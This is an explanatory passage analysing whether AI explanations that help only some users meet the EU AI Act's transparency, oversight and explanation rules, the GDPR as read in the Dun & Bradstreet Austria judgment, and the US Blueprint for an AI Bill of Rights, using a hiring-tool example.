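# Do AI explanations that help only some users satisfy the EU AI Act and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

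## What do the two documents say about explanations, and do they bind anyone today?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 2022 white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on protecting the public from harm by automated systems.

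Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The companies must also supply instructions for use. The Blueprint is primarily concerned with the people affected by an automated system. Under its principle of "notice and explanation", they should know how and why the system contributed to an outcome that affects them, and the explanations should be meaningful and useful to them and to those who operate the system.

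One explanation may not work for every reader, even within a single profession. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human-resources managers in Germany a recruiting screen, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations raised some managers' scores on factual questions about the screen, lowered others', and made no clear difference to the rest. It is not obvious whether a system with results like these would satisfy either document.

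### A hiring tool and the people around it

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the AI Act, this company is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. An employer that buys the software and uses it to fill posts is the deployer. The recruiter who works through the ranked list works for the deployer. The applicants are affected persons, because the employer uses the ranking to help decide which of them get an interview. They normally see neither the list nor anything the software displays beside it.

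"User" is ambiguous here. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, equates users with deployers. But a rejected applicant who receives an explanation also uses it, probably for a different purpose. The recruiter has to decide whether to follow the ranking, while the applicant may want to know whether it was fair or what to change before applying again.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses under the Act, and uses a hiring decision to illustrate why opacity matters. If nobody can find out why a system reached a result, it is hard to tell whether the result unfairly disadvantaged someone.

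Kalff and Simbeck modelled their screen on a ranking tool already on the market, working from the vendor's advertising pictures. In those pictures the top-ranked applicant had an A grade despite a much lower "skill match" than the applicants further down, and nothing on the screen explained the order. There might have been a good reason for it or the system might have made a mistake, and a recruiter could not have told which. Most of the AI dashboards they looked at did not even label their results as AI-generated. Advertising pictures may omit things that the real product displays, so this is only weak evidence about the products themselves.

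### Three kinds of explanation

The researchers then added three kinds of explanation to the screen, one for each group of managers. The details in the following illustrations are invented.

An *important-features* explanation lists the information that most affected a result. For an applicant ranked ninth, it might show that eight years of experience raised the score and that a missing language certificate lowered it.

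A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, with the certificate, this applicant would have come fourth. Kalff and Simbeck labeled this version "What if?".

An explanation of the *general model criteria* describes what the tool considers for every applicant, for instance experience first, then qualifications, then languages.

Important features and counterfactuals are both output explanations, which researchers also call "local": they explain why the system produced one particular result. The model criteria are "global" because they describe the system as a whole, so a recruiter who knows only the criteria cannot tell why the ninth applicant came ninth. A counterfactual identifies one change that would have been enough to change the applicant's rank, but it doesn't show what else affected the ranking.

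Each kind of explanation also requires some background knowledge. Kalff and Simbeck point out that a list of feature weights makes sense only to someone who knows roughly how developers train and evaluate a model, and that an explanation of one applicant's position requires the reader to understand that the same feature can contribute differently from case to case. A recruiter who misses this second point might wrongly conclude from the example above, even though the display is accurate, that a language certificate is worth five places to any applicant.

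### Article 13 is binding law that does not apply yet

An EU regulation binds directly in every member state, without national legislation. Article 13 is part of such a regulation, but no provider has to comply with it today. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules. Weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

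The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules apply from 2 December 2027; for those that are part of a regulated product under Annex I, from 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, another law firm's briefing, places employment in the first group and toys, lifts and medical devices in the second, and notes that the substance of Annex III did not change. The rules therefore apply to the hiring tool from 2 December 2027.

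Sources disagree on when the EU adopted the amendment. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the Council's adoption on 29 June. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the regulation itself to 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, which matches none of these steps and may be a mistake for 29 June. The dates when the high-risk rules start to apply are not in dispute.

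The amending regulation did not change Article 13. Its list of amendments goes from Article 11, on technical documentation, straight to Article 17, on quality management. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and flags amended passages, shows none there. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) complains that the whole reform was more cosmetic than real and only bought Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper cuts, but "bought time" is about right as a description of what happened to Article 13.

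The EU wanted the time mainly because supporting measures, including harmonised standards, were late. These standards are technical specifications. Once the Official Journal has published their references, any system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard to consult on what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

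Two qualifications affect how much Article 13 will cover even after the new dates.

- **Older systems.** A high-risk system already on the market before its starting date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation counts from the first unit of a given type and model. If the provider of the hiring tool sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 in any case. Few software companies leave a product alone for years, so the exemption may be narrower in practice than on paper, though much will depend on what counts as a significant change.
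- **Regulated products.** The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements, possibly including Article 13, for Annex I products whose own safety legislation already gives equivalent protection. This cannot affect a hiring tool that is high-risk only because of Annex III.

Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system and judge its output. The 2026 amendment weakened this to a duty to support the development of literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a given level. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations early. An employer using the hiring tool this month may therefore have to act on its recruiters' training,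 while the tool's provider has no duty under Article 13 to make the ranking interpretable to them.

### The Blueprint never bound anyone

The Blueprint followed a year of public consultation and sets out five principles, the fourth of which is notice and explanation. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. It lists employment among those opportunities, so it covers hiring tools used in the United States.

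Falling within the Blueprint has no legal consequence, however. It opens with a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right enforceable in court and does not direct how anyone should interpret existing statutes. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws. A week after the Blueprint's publication, Winters (2022), counsel for the privacy group EPIC, quoted the disclaimer in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* but still thought the Blueprint useful as a list of concrete expectations. EPIC planned to press for laws that would make such protections binding.

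For a while, the Blueprint had an indirect route to legal effect within the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint as one source for those practices. The office issued them in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies, among other things, to notify people when AI use led to an adverse decision about them.

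President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. That April, the budget office replaced M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI with M-25-21 and M-25-22. M-25-21 kept some safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal. None of these memoranda has ever governed a private employer's choice of hiring software.

The Blueprint never had legal force, so it did not need to be repealed, and a provider that falls short of it breaks no law by doing so. It remains online in the Biden White House archive. It is still worth testing explanations against because it is an unusually direct official statement of what an explanation should do for the person who receives it.

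### Three questions inside one

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool asks 100 recruiters ten factual questions about the ranking, with and without its "What if?" display. With the display, 60 recruiters answer two more questions correctly, 25 do the same, and 15 answer two fewer correctly. The average change is (60 × 2 − 15 × 2) / 100, a gain of 0.9 correct answers per recruiter. The subgroup effect, meaning the change within one group of users, is a loss of two correct answers for the last 15. Any real test could also show an average gain while some users do worse.

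Whether this display is good enough depends on whom an explanation must serve, what it must enable them to do, and how many of them it must work for. The test included no applicants, so it doesn't show whether the display would help a rejected one. Correct answers about a ranking are some evidence, but not proof, that a recruiter could spot a bad one and overrule it, and an applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs something different. An explanation might have to work for the average recruiter, most recruiters, or every recruiter who will rely on the tool, including the 15 whom the display misled. Article 13 and the Blueprint are both specific about the first two points, but neither gives a number for the third.

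## Who is the user in Article 13, and what must that person be able to do?

Article 13 of the final Act is headed "Transparency and provision of information to deployers" and does not use the word "user". The European Commission's 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", meaning an organisation or person using a system under its own authority. In commentary on the proposal, "user" therefore normally means the employer, not the recruiter who operates the system.

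For the hiring tool, then, the user in Article 13 is the employer. But its recruiters read the ranking, and some of them may understand it much better than others. Most of the difficulty with Article 13 arises because the legal user is not the person reading the ranking.

### What the three paragraphs ask of the provider

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13(1) requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers" both to interpret what it produces and to make appropriate use of it. The provider must design and develop the system to achieve this, so a good manual probably can't make up for a screen that nobody can interpret.

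Under paragraph 1, the provider must make it possible both to interpret an output and to use it appropriately, which are different abilities. A recruiter might explain correctly why an applicant came ninth and still reject everyone below fifth place without opening their files. Another might understand little about how the ranking works but treat it cautiously and read every application.

"Enable" is weaker than "ensure". If a recruiter ignores a clear explanation, the provider has arguably still enabled the employer to interpret the output. The word also implies a level of ability, not an amount of improvement, which matters when judging experimental results. In the invented test of the "What if?" display, 25 of 100 recruiters scored the same with and without it. If those 25 answered nine out of ten questions correctly both times, they could probably interpret the ranking without the display.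 They probably couldn't interpret it in either case if they answered only three correctly. The 15 who lost two correct answers might have dropped from ten to eight or from five to three. A regulator who knows only that an explanation helped some recruiters and not others therefore can't tell whether the system meets paragraph 1.

Article 13 does not quantify "sufficiently". The word presumably means transparent enough for the two abilities named in the same sentence. Paragraph 1 also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", chosen in light of the duties that Section 3 of the same chapter places on providers and deployers. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, objected that the draft Act did not specify what was appropriate for different applications or tasks. The same objection applies to the final wording.

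Paragraph 2 requires the instructions for use to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information that is relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". Being concise conflicts with being complete. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (Maxwell and Dumas, Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2023) describes the same conflict in data protection law. Privacy notices have to be short and plain, but simplifying them means leaving out information that some readers need, and this has created considerable legal uncertainty about what to disclose.

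Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the instructions, and probably no one person needs all of them. The hardware requirements matter mostly to an IT department, the accuracy figures to whoever decides to buy the tool, and the help with interpreting results to the recruiters. Two items concern explaining outputs, and both begin with "where applicable". One covers the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". The other covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Another item, which is not qualified by "where applicable", covers the human oversight measures, including any technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

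Article 13(3)(b)(v) requires the provider to disclose, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends deployers to use it. For the hiring tool, these are the applicants. The provider might have to disclose that the tool ranks applicants over 50 less accurately than younger ones. This item would not require it to disclose that the explanations work badly for *recruiters* over 50, and nothing else in paragraph 3 expressly requires it to disclose how well different readers understand the system.

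A provider that knows of such a problem may still have to mention it. Article 13(3)(b)(iii) covers any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That seems to include a "What if?" display that regularly leads some recruiters to reject applicants for a reason that did not affect their rank. This is an inference from the wording, and a provider could reply that the item covers the system's use in general, not the weaknesses of particular readers.

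### One competent employee, or everyone who works with the ranking?

The Act defines a deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed recruiter who runs the hiring tool alone is therefore both the deployer and the person operating the tool. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that a doctor using a diagnostic model "could be a deployer". This seems right for a doctor in private practice, but a doctor employed by a hospital is harder to fit into the definition because the hospital usually has authority over the system.

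In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) examine a hospital case in detail ("XAI" means explainable AI). Their system, still in development, predicts each intensive-care patient's remaining length of stay and chances of death and readmission. When the unit is full, clinicians use these predictions to help decide whom to move to another ward. Hummel and colleagues identify the hospital's management as the deployer, the clinicians as the users, and the patients as affected persons. Most of the clinicians know little about machine learning. Assistant doctors, who sometimes make the transfer decision, also have less clinical experience to help them recognize a wrong prediction.

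On an organisational reading of Article 13, the hospital can interpret the output if anyone who works there can. This reading has some merit, because the Act treats the hospital as a single party and people ordinarily talk about organisations this way. A firm can read Japanese contracts, for example, if it employs one person who reads Japanese, but only if the contracts reach that person. If an assistant doctor decides alone at night which patient to move, a data scientist elsewhere in the building who understands the model does not help the hospital use the prediction appropriately.

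On an individual reading, everyone who works with the output must be able to interpret it. This better reflects how organisations use AI, but it is hard to apply literally. A provider must design the system before selling it and cannot know everyone its customers will employ. If one new recruiter skipped the training and could not interpret the output, the provider would be in breach.

Neither reading seems right as it stands. Several neighbouring provisions help to narrow the choice.

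### The people in charge of oversight are the best candidates

Recitals explain a regulation's purpose and guide its interpretation, but create no duties of their own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, a copy of the official text with definitions added, providers should make their documentation understandable "taking into account the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers". Because of the word "foreseeable", a provider does not have to anticipate every unusual reader. But it should consider recruiters with no technical training if it sells to personnel departments, since it can easily foresee that they will be among its users. And a provider that has tested its explanations and found that they mislead 15 recruiters in 100 can foresee that they will mislead others.

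Other parts of Recital 72 fit the organisational reading better. The information should help deployers choose the correct system in light of their legal duties, which is a task for management. The instructions should also include illustrative examples where appropriate, such as the system's limitations and uses to avoid, and be in a language that target deployers can easily understand, as determined by the member state concerned. The recital therefore covers both buyers and operators without distinguishing between them.

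Article 9(5), part of the Act's rules on risk management, requires providers to consider who will use a system when they choose measures to reduce risk. In the Council of the European Union's text of the Act as adopted in 2024, they must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, as well as the probable context of use. Education is an attribute of people, not companies, so this requirement only makes sense if it refers to the deployer's staff. Article 9(5) also lists the information required by Article 13 among the ways to reduce risk, alongside better design and training.

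Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain, provided it is acceptable. If misreading an explanation is one of the risks of using the hiring tool, the provider must reduce it, and may then be able to defend a system that a few recruiters still misread. That defence would depend on the consequences, since a misreading that makes a recruiter spend longer on an application is easier to accept than one that systematically excludes qualified people.

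Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific about who has to understand the system. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as of July 2026, paragraph 4 refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The provider must supply the system so that these people can, "as appropriate and proportionate", correctly interpret its output, understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output.

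That describes the required abilities more fully than Article 13 does, but it is less demanding than the 2021 proposal, which would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Gyevnar and colleagues thought this impossible for black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot follow. The final text requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". A recruiter doesn't need to know what happens inside the hiring tool, but should know, for example, that it handles career breaks badly.

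Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. *Recital 91* describes a slightly wider group, those the deployer assigns to carry out the instructions for use and human oversight, and adds that they need an adequate level of AI literacy. Under the Act, the provider must therefore make the output interpretable to suitably competent people, and the deployer must put such people in charge of it.

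Together, these provisions suggest that the people the deployer assigns to oversee the output must be able to interpret it with the knowledge the provider could have expected them to have. They may be a single analyst or every recruiter in the company, depending on how the employer organises the work.

Suppose an employer has 20 recruiters and one analyst who understands the system's ranking of applicants well. If each recruiter decides alone whom to reject, all 20 are overseeing the system and need to be able to interpret the ranking. If the analyst reviews every shortlist before anyone is rejected, the analyst's understanding may be enough for Article 14, although recruiters who misread the ranking will send worse shortlists. If the analyst is nominally in charge but reviews only a sample once a quarter, the arrangement probably fails, because Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively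 oversee the system while it is in use.

To some extent, this lets employers make up for a tool's bad design by appointing an expert, and the Act seems to accept that. Article 14(3) allows a provider to build oversight measures into the system or to specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe those measures. A provider could therefore specify that only recruiters with certain training should act on the "What if?" display. But it could not reasonably do so if almost none of its customers employ such people, since Recital 72 and Article 9(5) both refer to the knowledge that the provider should actually expect.

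The Act sets a minimum number of overseers in one case. Under Article 14(5), a deployer of certain remote biometric identification systems may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The Act sets no such minimum for hiring tools. This is some evidence that the legislators did not want one there, but it doesn't show that one competent person always suffices, because Article 14(5) concerns the checking of individual results, not how many members of staff can understand the system.

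None of this sets the share of overseers who may fail to understand the output. "As appropriate and proportionate" could excuse a provider whose explanation of a low-stakes feature confuses a few of them. It would be a weak excuse if the confusion made them unable to spot a wrongful rejection, the sort of harm Article 14 exists to prevent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14(2) to point out that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, including transparency. An overseer who misunderstands the output is poorly placed to catch those risks.

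### Article 13 does not clearly require output explanations

Commentators disagree about whether a provider must explain individual outputs or only the system in general. Maxwell and Dumas read the 2021 proposal as requiring documentation and notices about the system as a whole, with no specific requirement to explain individual outputs. They regretted this because they considered output explanations essential for effective oversight, and they recommended that the Commission issue guidance on when such explanations are necessary.

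The final text is somewhat stronger than the proposal because it adds two "where applicable" items, on explaining and interpreting outputs. But the item on explanation requires the provider to describe what the system can do to explain its output, and does not obviously require the provider to build such a feature if the system has none. Article 14(4)(c) has a similar limit, since it says overseers should be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Gyevnar and colleagues took the draft version of this passage as a reference to explainable AI, and concluded that Article 14 seemed to require explanations after a decision. The words "for example" and "available" weaken that conclusion.

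Article 13 is probably best read as requiring output explanations only when deployers could not otherwise interpret the output and use it appropriately. A tool that adds up five published scores may need no separate explanation for each applicant, since a recruiter can redo the sum. A recruiter cannot check the hiring tool's ranking this way, so paragraph 1 may require an output explanation, even though paragraph 3 requires the provider to describe one only "where applicable". The provider could instead comply by using a simpler model.

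Supplying an explanation does not settle the matter either. Günther and colleagues show why with a model that predicts chronic heart disease. They explain its predictions with SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into contributions from each piece of information about the patient:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

For one 43-year-old patient, the contribution of age was −0.22, so age lowered the predicted risk. A chart of many patients showed this contribution rising with age. With some models, a doctor would be wrong to conclude from such a chart that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older, although that is the natural conclusion. In one example, the predicted risk *fell* when the researchers raised only the patient's age, even though the contributions in the chart seemed to increase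 with age. Each contribution can depend on all the information about the patient, so changing the age may also change the contribution of, say, chest pain during exercise, and the chart for age does not show that.

The chart in this example is accurate, and it is an output explanation in the ordinary sense, but a doctor who draws the natural conclusion from it has misinterpreted the output. Under Article 13(1), the chart's accuracy should not count in the provider's favour if the provider designed it for doctors who could not have known how to read it.

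Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" to the chart. For the 50 patients most similar to the patient in question, the provider varies the age, records the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction, and draws them as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can roughly rely on the natural reading of the chart. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the chart does not reflect how the prediction changes with age. The provider, rather than the reader, then has to work out what the explanation does and doesn't show, which fits the word "enable" well. However, Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on readers, and claim only that the cards "could help" providers meet Article 13. The heart-disease card is fairly technical, so it might help some doctors and confuse others.

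### Should transparency empower people or prove compliance?

The most common classification of the Act's transparency rules comes from Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), who analysed the Commission's proposal in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*. They found two purposes in Article 13(1). Transparency is "user-empowering" when it helps people using a system to interpret its output and use it correctly. It is "compliance-oriented" when it helps someone verify that the provider and the deployer have met their obligations, for example through technical documentation that describes a system's general logic.

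Whether an explanation that helps only some users is enough depends largely on its purpose. One that a trained auditor can follow but that confuses most recruiters may be enough to show that the provider has met its obligations, but it fails if the aim is to empower the recruiters who work with the system. Gyevnar and colleagues expected compliance to take priority in practice. Industry strongly influences the bodies that write technical standards, so the researchers thought those bodies would emphasise documentation over understanding. They also noticed that the draft Act did not address how to account for explanations' actual effects on users, even though a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none.

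The final text of Article 13(1) keeps both purposes. Its first sentence is about interpreting and using the output, and its second ties the type and degree of transparency to "achieving compliance with the relevant obligations of the provider and deployer". Even the compliance purpose depends on whether the staff in charge, and not only auditors, can understand what they see, because the deployer's obligations include assigning competent people to oversee the system, who are expected to interpret its output correctly. Sovrano and colleagues found a similar overlap in the proposal, under which the deployer had to suspend a system and inform the provider when a risk was likely to arise. A deployer can hardly do that without understanding the system well enough to recognise the risk.

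Hummel and colleagues are less satisfied with the Act. They think it leaves providers and deployers to account for the perspectives of end users and affected persons, and that it specifies neither technical methods nor thresholds. They want specialists in explainable AI to fill the gap by finding out what clinicians need and passing it up through hospital management to the provider as design requirements. This seems sensible, but it is more good practice than legal duty. A provider that didn't consult clinicians but still produced an interpretable system would comply with Article 13.

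### The Commission has not yet interpreted these requirements

Official guidance could settle some of this. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but they only cover whether a system is high-risk. According to the draft, further guidelines will help providers and deployers comply with the requirements themselves. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor's blog and not the strongest source, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and that a final version was due by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, neither the final version nor any guidelines on Article 13 appear to have been published.

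In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) also issued guidelines on "transparency obligations", which a reader looking for help with Article 13 may well find instead. These guidelines cover Article 50, whose obligations took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to a separate category of AI systems that pose transparency risks. They do not specify how well a recruiter must understand a ranking.

Under the draft classification guidelines, a system's "intended purpose" depends on the provider's advertising and sales material as well as the instructions for use. That purpose matters both for classifying the system and for assessing whether it meets the high-risk requirements. The European Commission adds that a provider can't escape classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. By analogy, a provider that advertises its hiring tool to small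 firms as needing no expertise should not be able to claim under Article 13, in a footnote to the instructions, that its target deployers all employ statisticians. The guidelines do not draw this conclusion, but Recital 72 supports a similar one.

Even final guidelines would not settle how to read Article 13, because the Commission describes its draft as non-binding and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to have a case on a provider's breach of Article 13 before the article starts to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, so until then providers have to choose an interpretation and be ready to defend it.

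### Article 13 does not give applicants an explanation to contest

Every duty to inform in Article 13 is one that the provider owes to the deployer, and the article does not mention contesting a decision. Technical papers sometimes mistake it for a right of the people whom a decision affects. Veldanda (2026), for instance, writes in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* that it requires high-risk systems to provide "transparent justifications" sufficient to "understand and contest decisions". Applicants benefit from Article 13 only indirectly, when a recruiter who understands the ranking catches an error in it. Article 86 deals separately with explanations to affected persons and places that duty on the deployer.

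The mistake changes which law Veldanda's measurements bear on, but it does not undermine the measurements themselves. Veldanda asked five language models to justify identical decisions about people who differed only in demographic attributes, often signalled by a name, and found differences in the length, tone and complexity of the justifications. If a model sent such texts to rejected applicants, Article 13 would be the wrong provision to invoke. If a hiring tool showed them to recruiters, however, the recruiters might be less able to interpret the results for some groups of applicants than for others, which could be a problem under Article 13(1).

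## What explanation does EU law owe to the person a decision affects?

A rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation under either of two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and gives this right when software makes a decision alone or nearly alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. Both laws require the explanation to be "meaningful", but so far the EU's highest court has issued a leading judgment only on the GDPR's requirement.

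### Article 86 fills gaps that other EU law leaves

Under Article 86, a person can demand that the deployer, here the employer, explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The article covers the systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, except those for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the person's own view counts, an applicant who suspects discrimination probably doesn't have to prove it before asking for an explanation.

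The employer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. If the hiring tool ranked 200 applicants and a recruiter opened only the top 20 files, the applicant in 90th place should learn that nobody read the application because it ranked too low. Article 86 does not expressly require an account of how the system works internally. But if the recruiter simply followed the ranking, the factors that put the applicant in 90th place are presumably among the main elements of the decision.

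Under Article 86(3), this right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The most important other provision is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It works together with Article 22, which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

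### Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 86, as its list of changes skips from Article 77 to Article 95. It did not expressly postpone Article 86 either, since the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act became generally applicable. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since then.

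The AI Act's right to an explanation probably can't help any rejected applicants yet, though. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they don't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market before that date, which include every hiring tool that employers use today. Employers benefit from this exemption because it covers "operators", a term that includes deployers.

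A private employer therefore has a fairly strong argument for refusing an Article 86 request now, and might have one for years if the system's design stays the same. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls the treatment of existing systems a "structural gap". An applicant could reply that legislators would have listed Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it. The Commission may not settle the matter soon, because its duty to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements covers Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

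### A refused phone contract worth ten euros a month

The leading case on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

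CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court did not consider enough for her to understand her score. The company disclosed nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then went to court again.

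The Administrative Court in Vienna had to determine exactly what the company owed CK, so it appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, whereas the profile behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

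The Vienna court asked what makes information "meaningful" under Article 15(1)(h), and whether the information must enable the person to verify it and challenge the decision. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) answered first, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, with an independent opinion that does not bind the Court of Justice. He began with a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held in that case that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. A company that only supplied a score could therefore owe CK an explanation.

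The SCHUFA ruling probably matters for hiring too. If recruiters almost always follow the tool's ranking, a court could treat the ranking as an automated decision and apply the GDPR. If they read every file and often depart from the ranking, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86. Applicants can rarely tell which happened, so it makes sense for them to invoke both the GDPR and Article 86.

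### A formula is not enough, but a "what if" may be

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful" in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Some language versions emphasise usefulness or relevance and others importance, while the English word can refer to the information's intelligibility or its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It held in paragraph 55 that the information mainly serves to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. It added in paragraph 56 that these rights would not fully serve their purpose unless people could first understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the process worked and its result.

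Dun & Bradstreet did not have to give CK everything on the expert's list. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the process, the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data, must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why CK's actual profile differed from the result it had told her. If it believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would then decide how much CK could see. Austria could not, as a rule, exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

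Paragraph 62 is the most practical part for designers of explanations. For profiling like CK's, the national court could accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the hiring tool's "What if?" display. However, the court does not have to find such an account sufficient, and "extent" may require more than a single example.

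Günther and colleagues show how a single example can mislead. In their illustration, a bank rejects a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that a larger balance would never count against her and that being two years older won't matter. Both assumptions are natural, but either may be false if the model is complex. She could then waste two years acting on a statement that was true and easy to understand.

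### Must this applicant understand, or applicants in general?

In its judgment, the Court did not discuss CK's abilities, such as whether she was good at mathematics or found official letters difficult, so its position on readers of differing ability has to be inferred.

Several paragraphs support an individual reading, on which the person who asked for the explanation must be able to understand it. Paragraph 49 refers to ensuring that "the data subject is able fully to understand" the information. ("Data subject" is the GDPR's term for the person whose data someone is using.) Paragraph 61 requires a description that lets the data subject understand which of "his or her" data the controller used. The purpose of the right also supports this reading, because CK needs to understand why she was refused in order to contest the refusal, and it does not help her that other customers would have understood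 the letter. Unlike a provider under Article 13, who must design for people it does not know, the controller knows who is asking when it gives the explanation.

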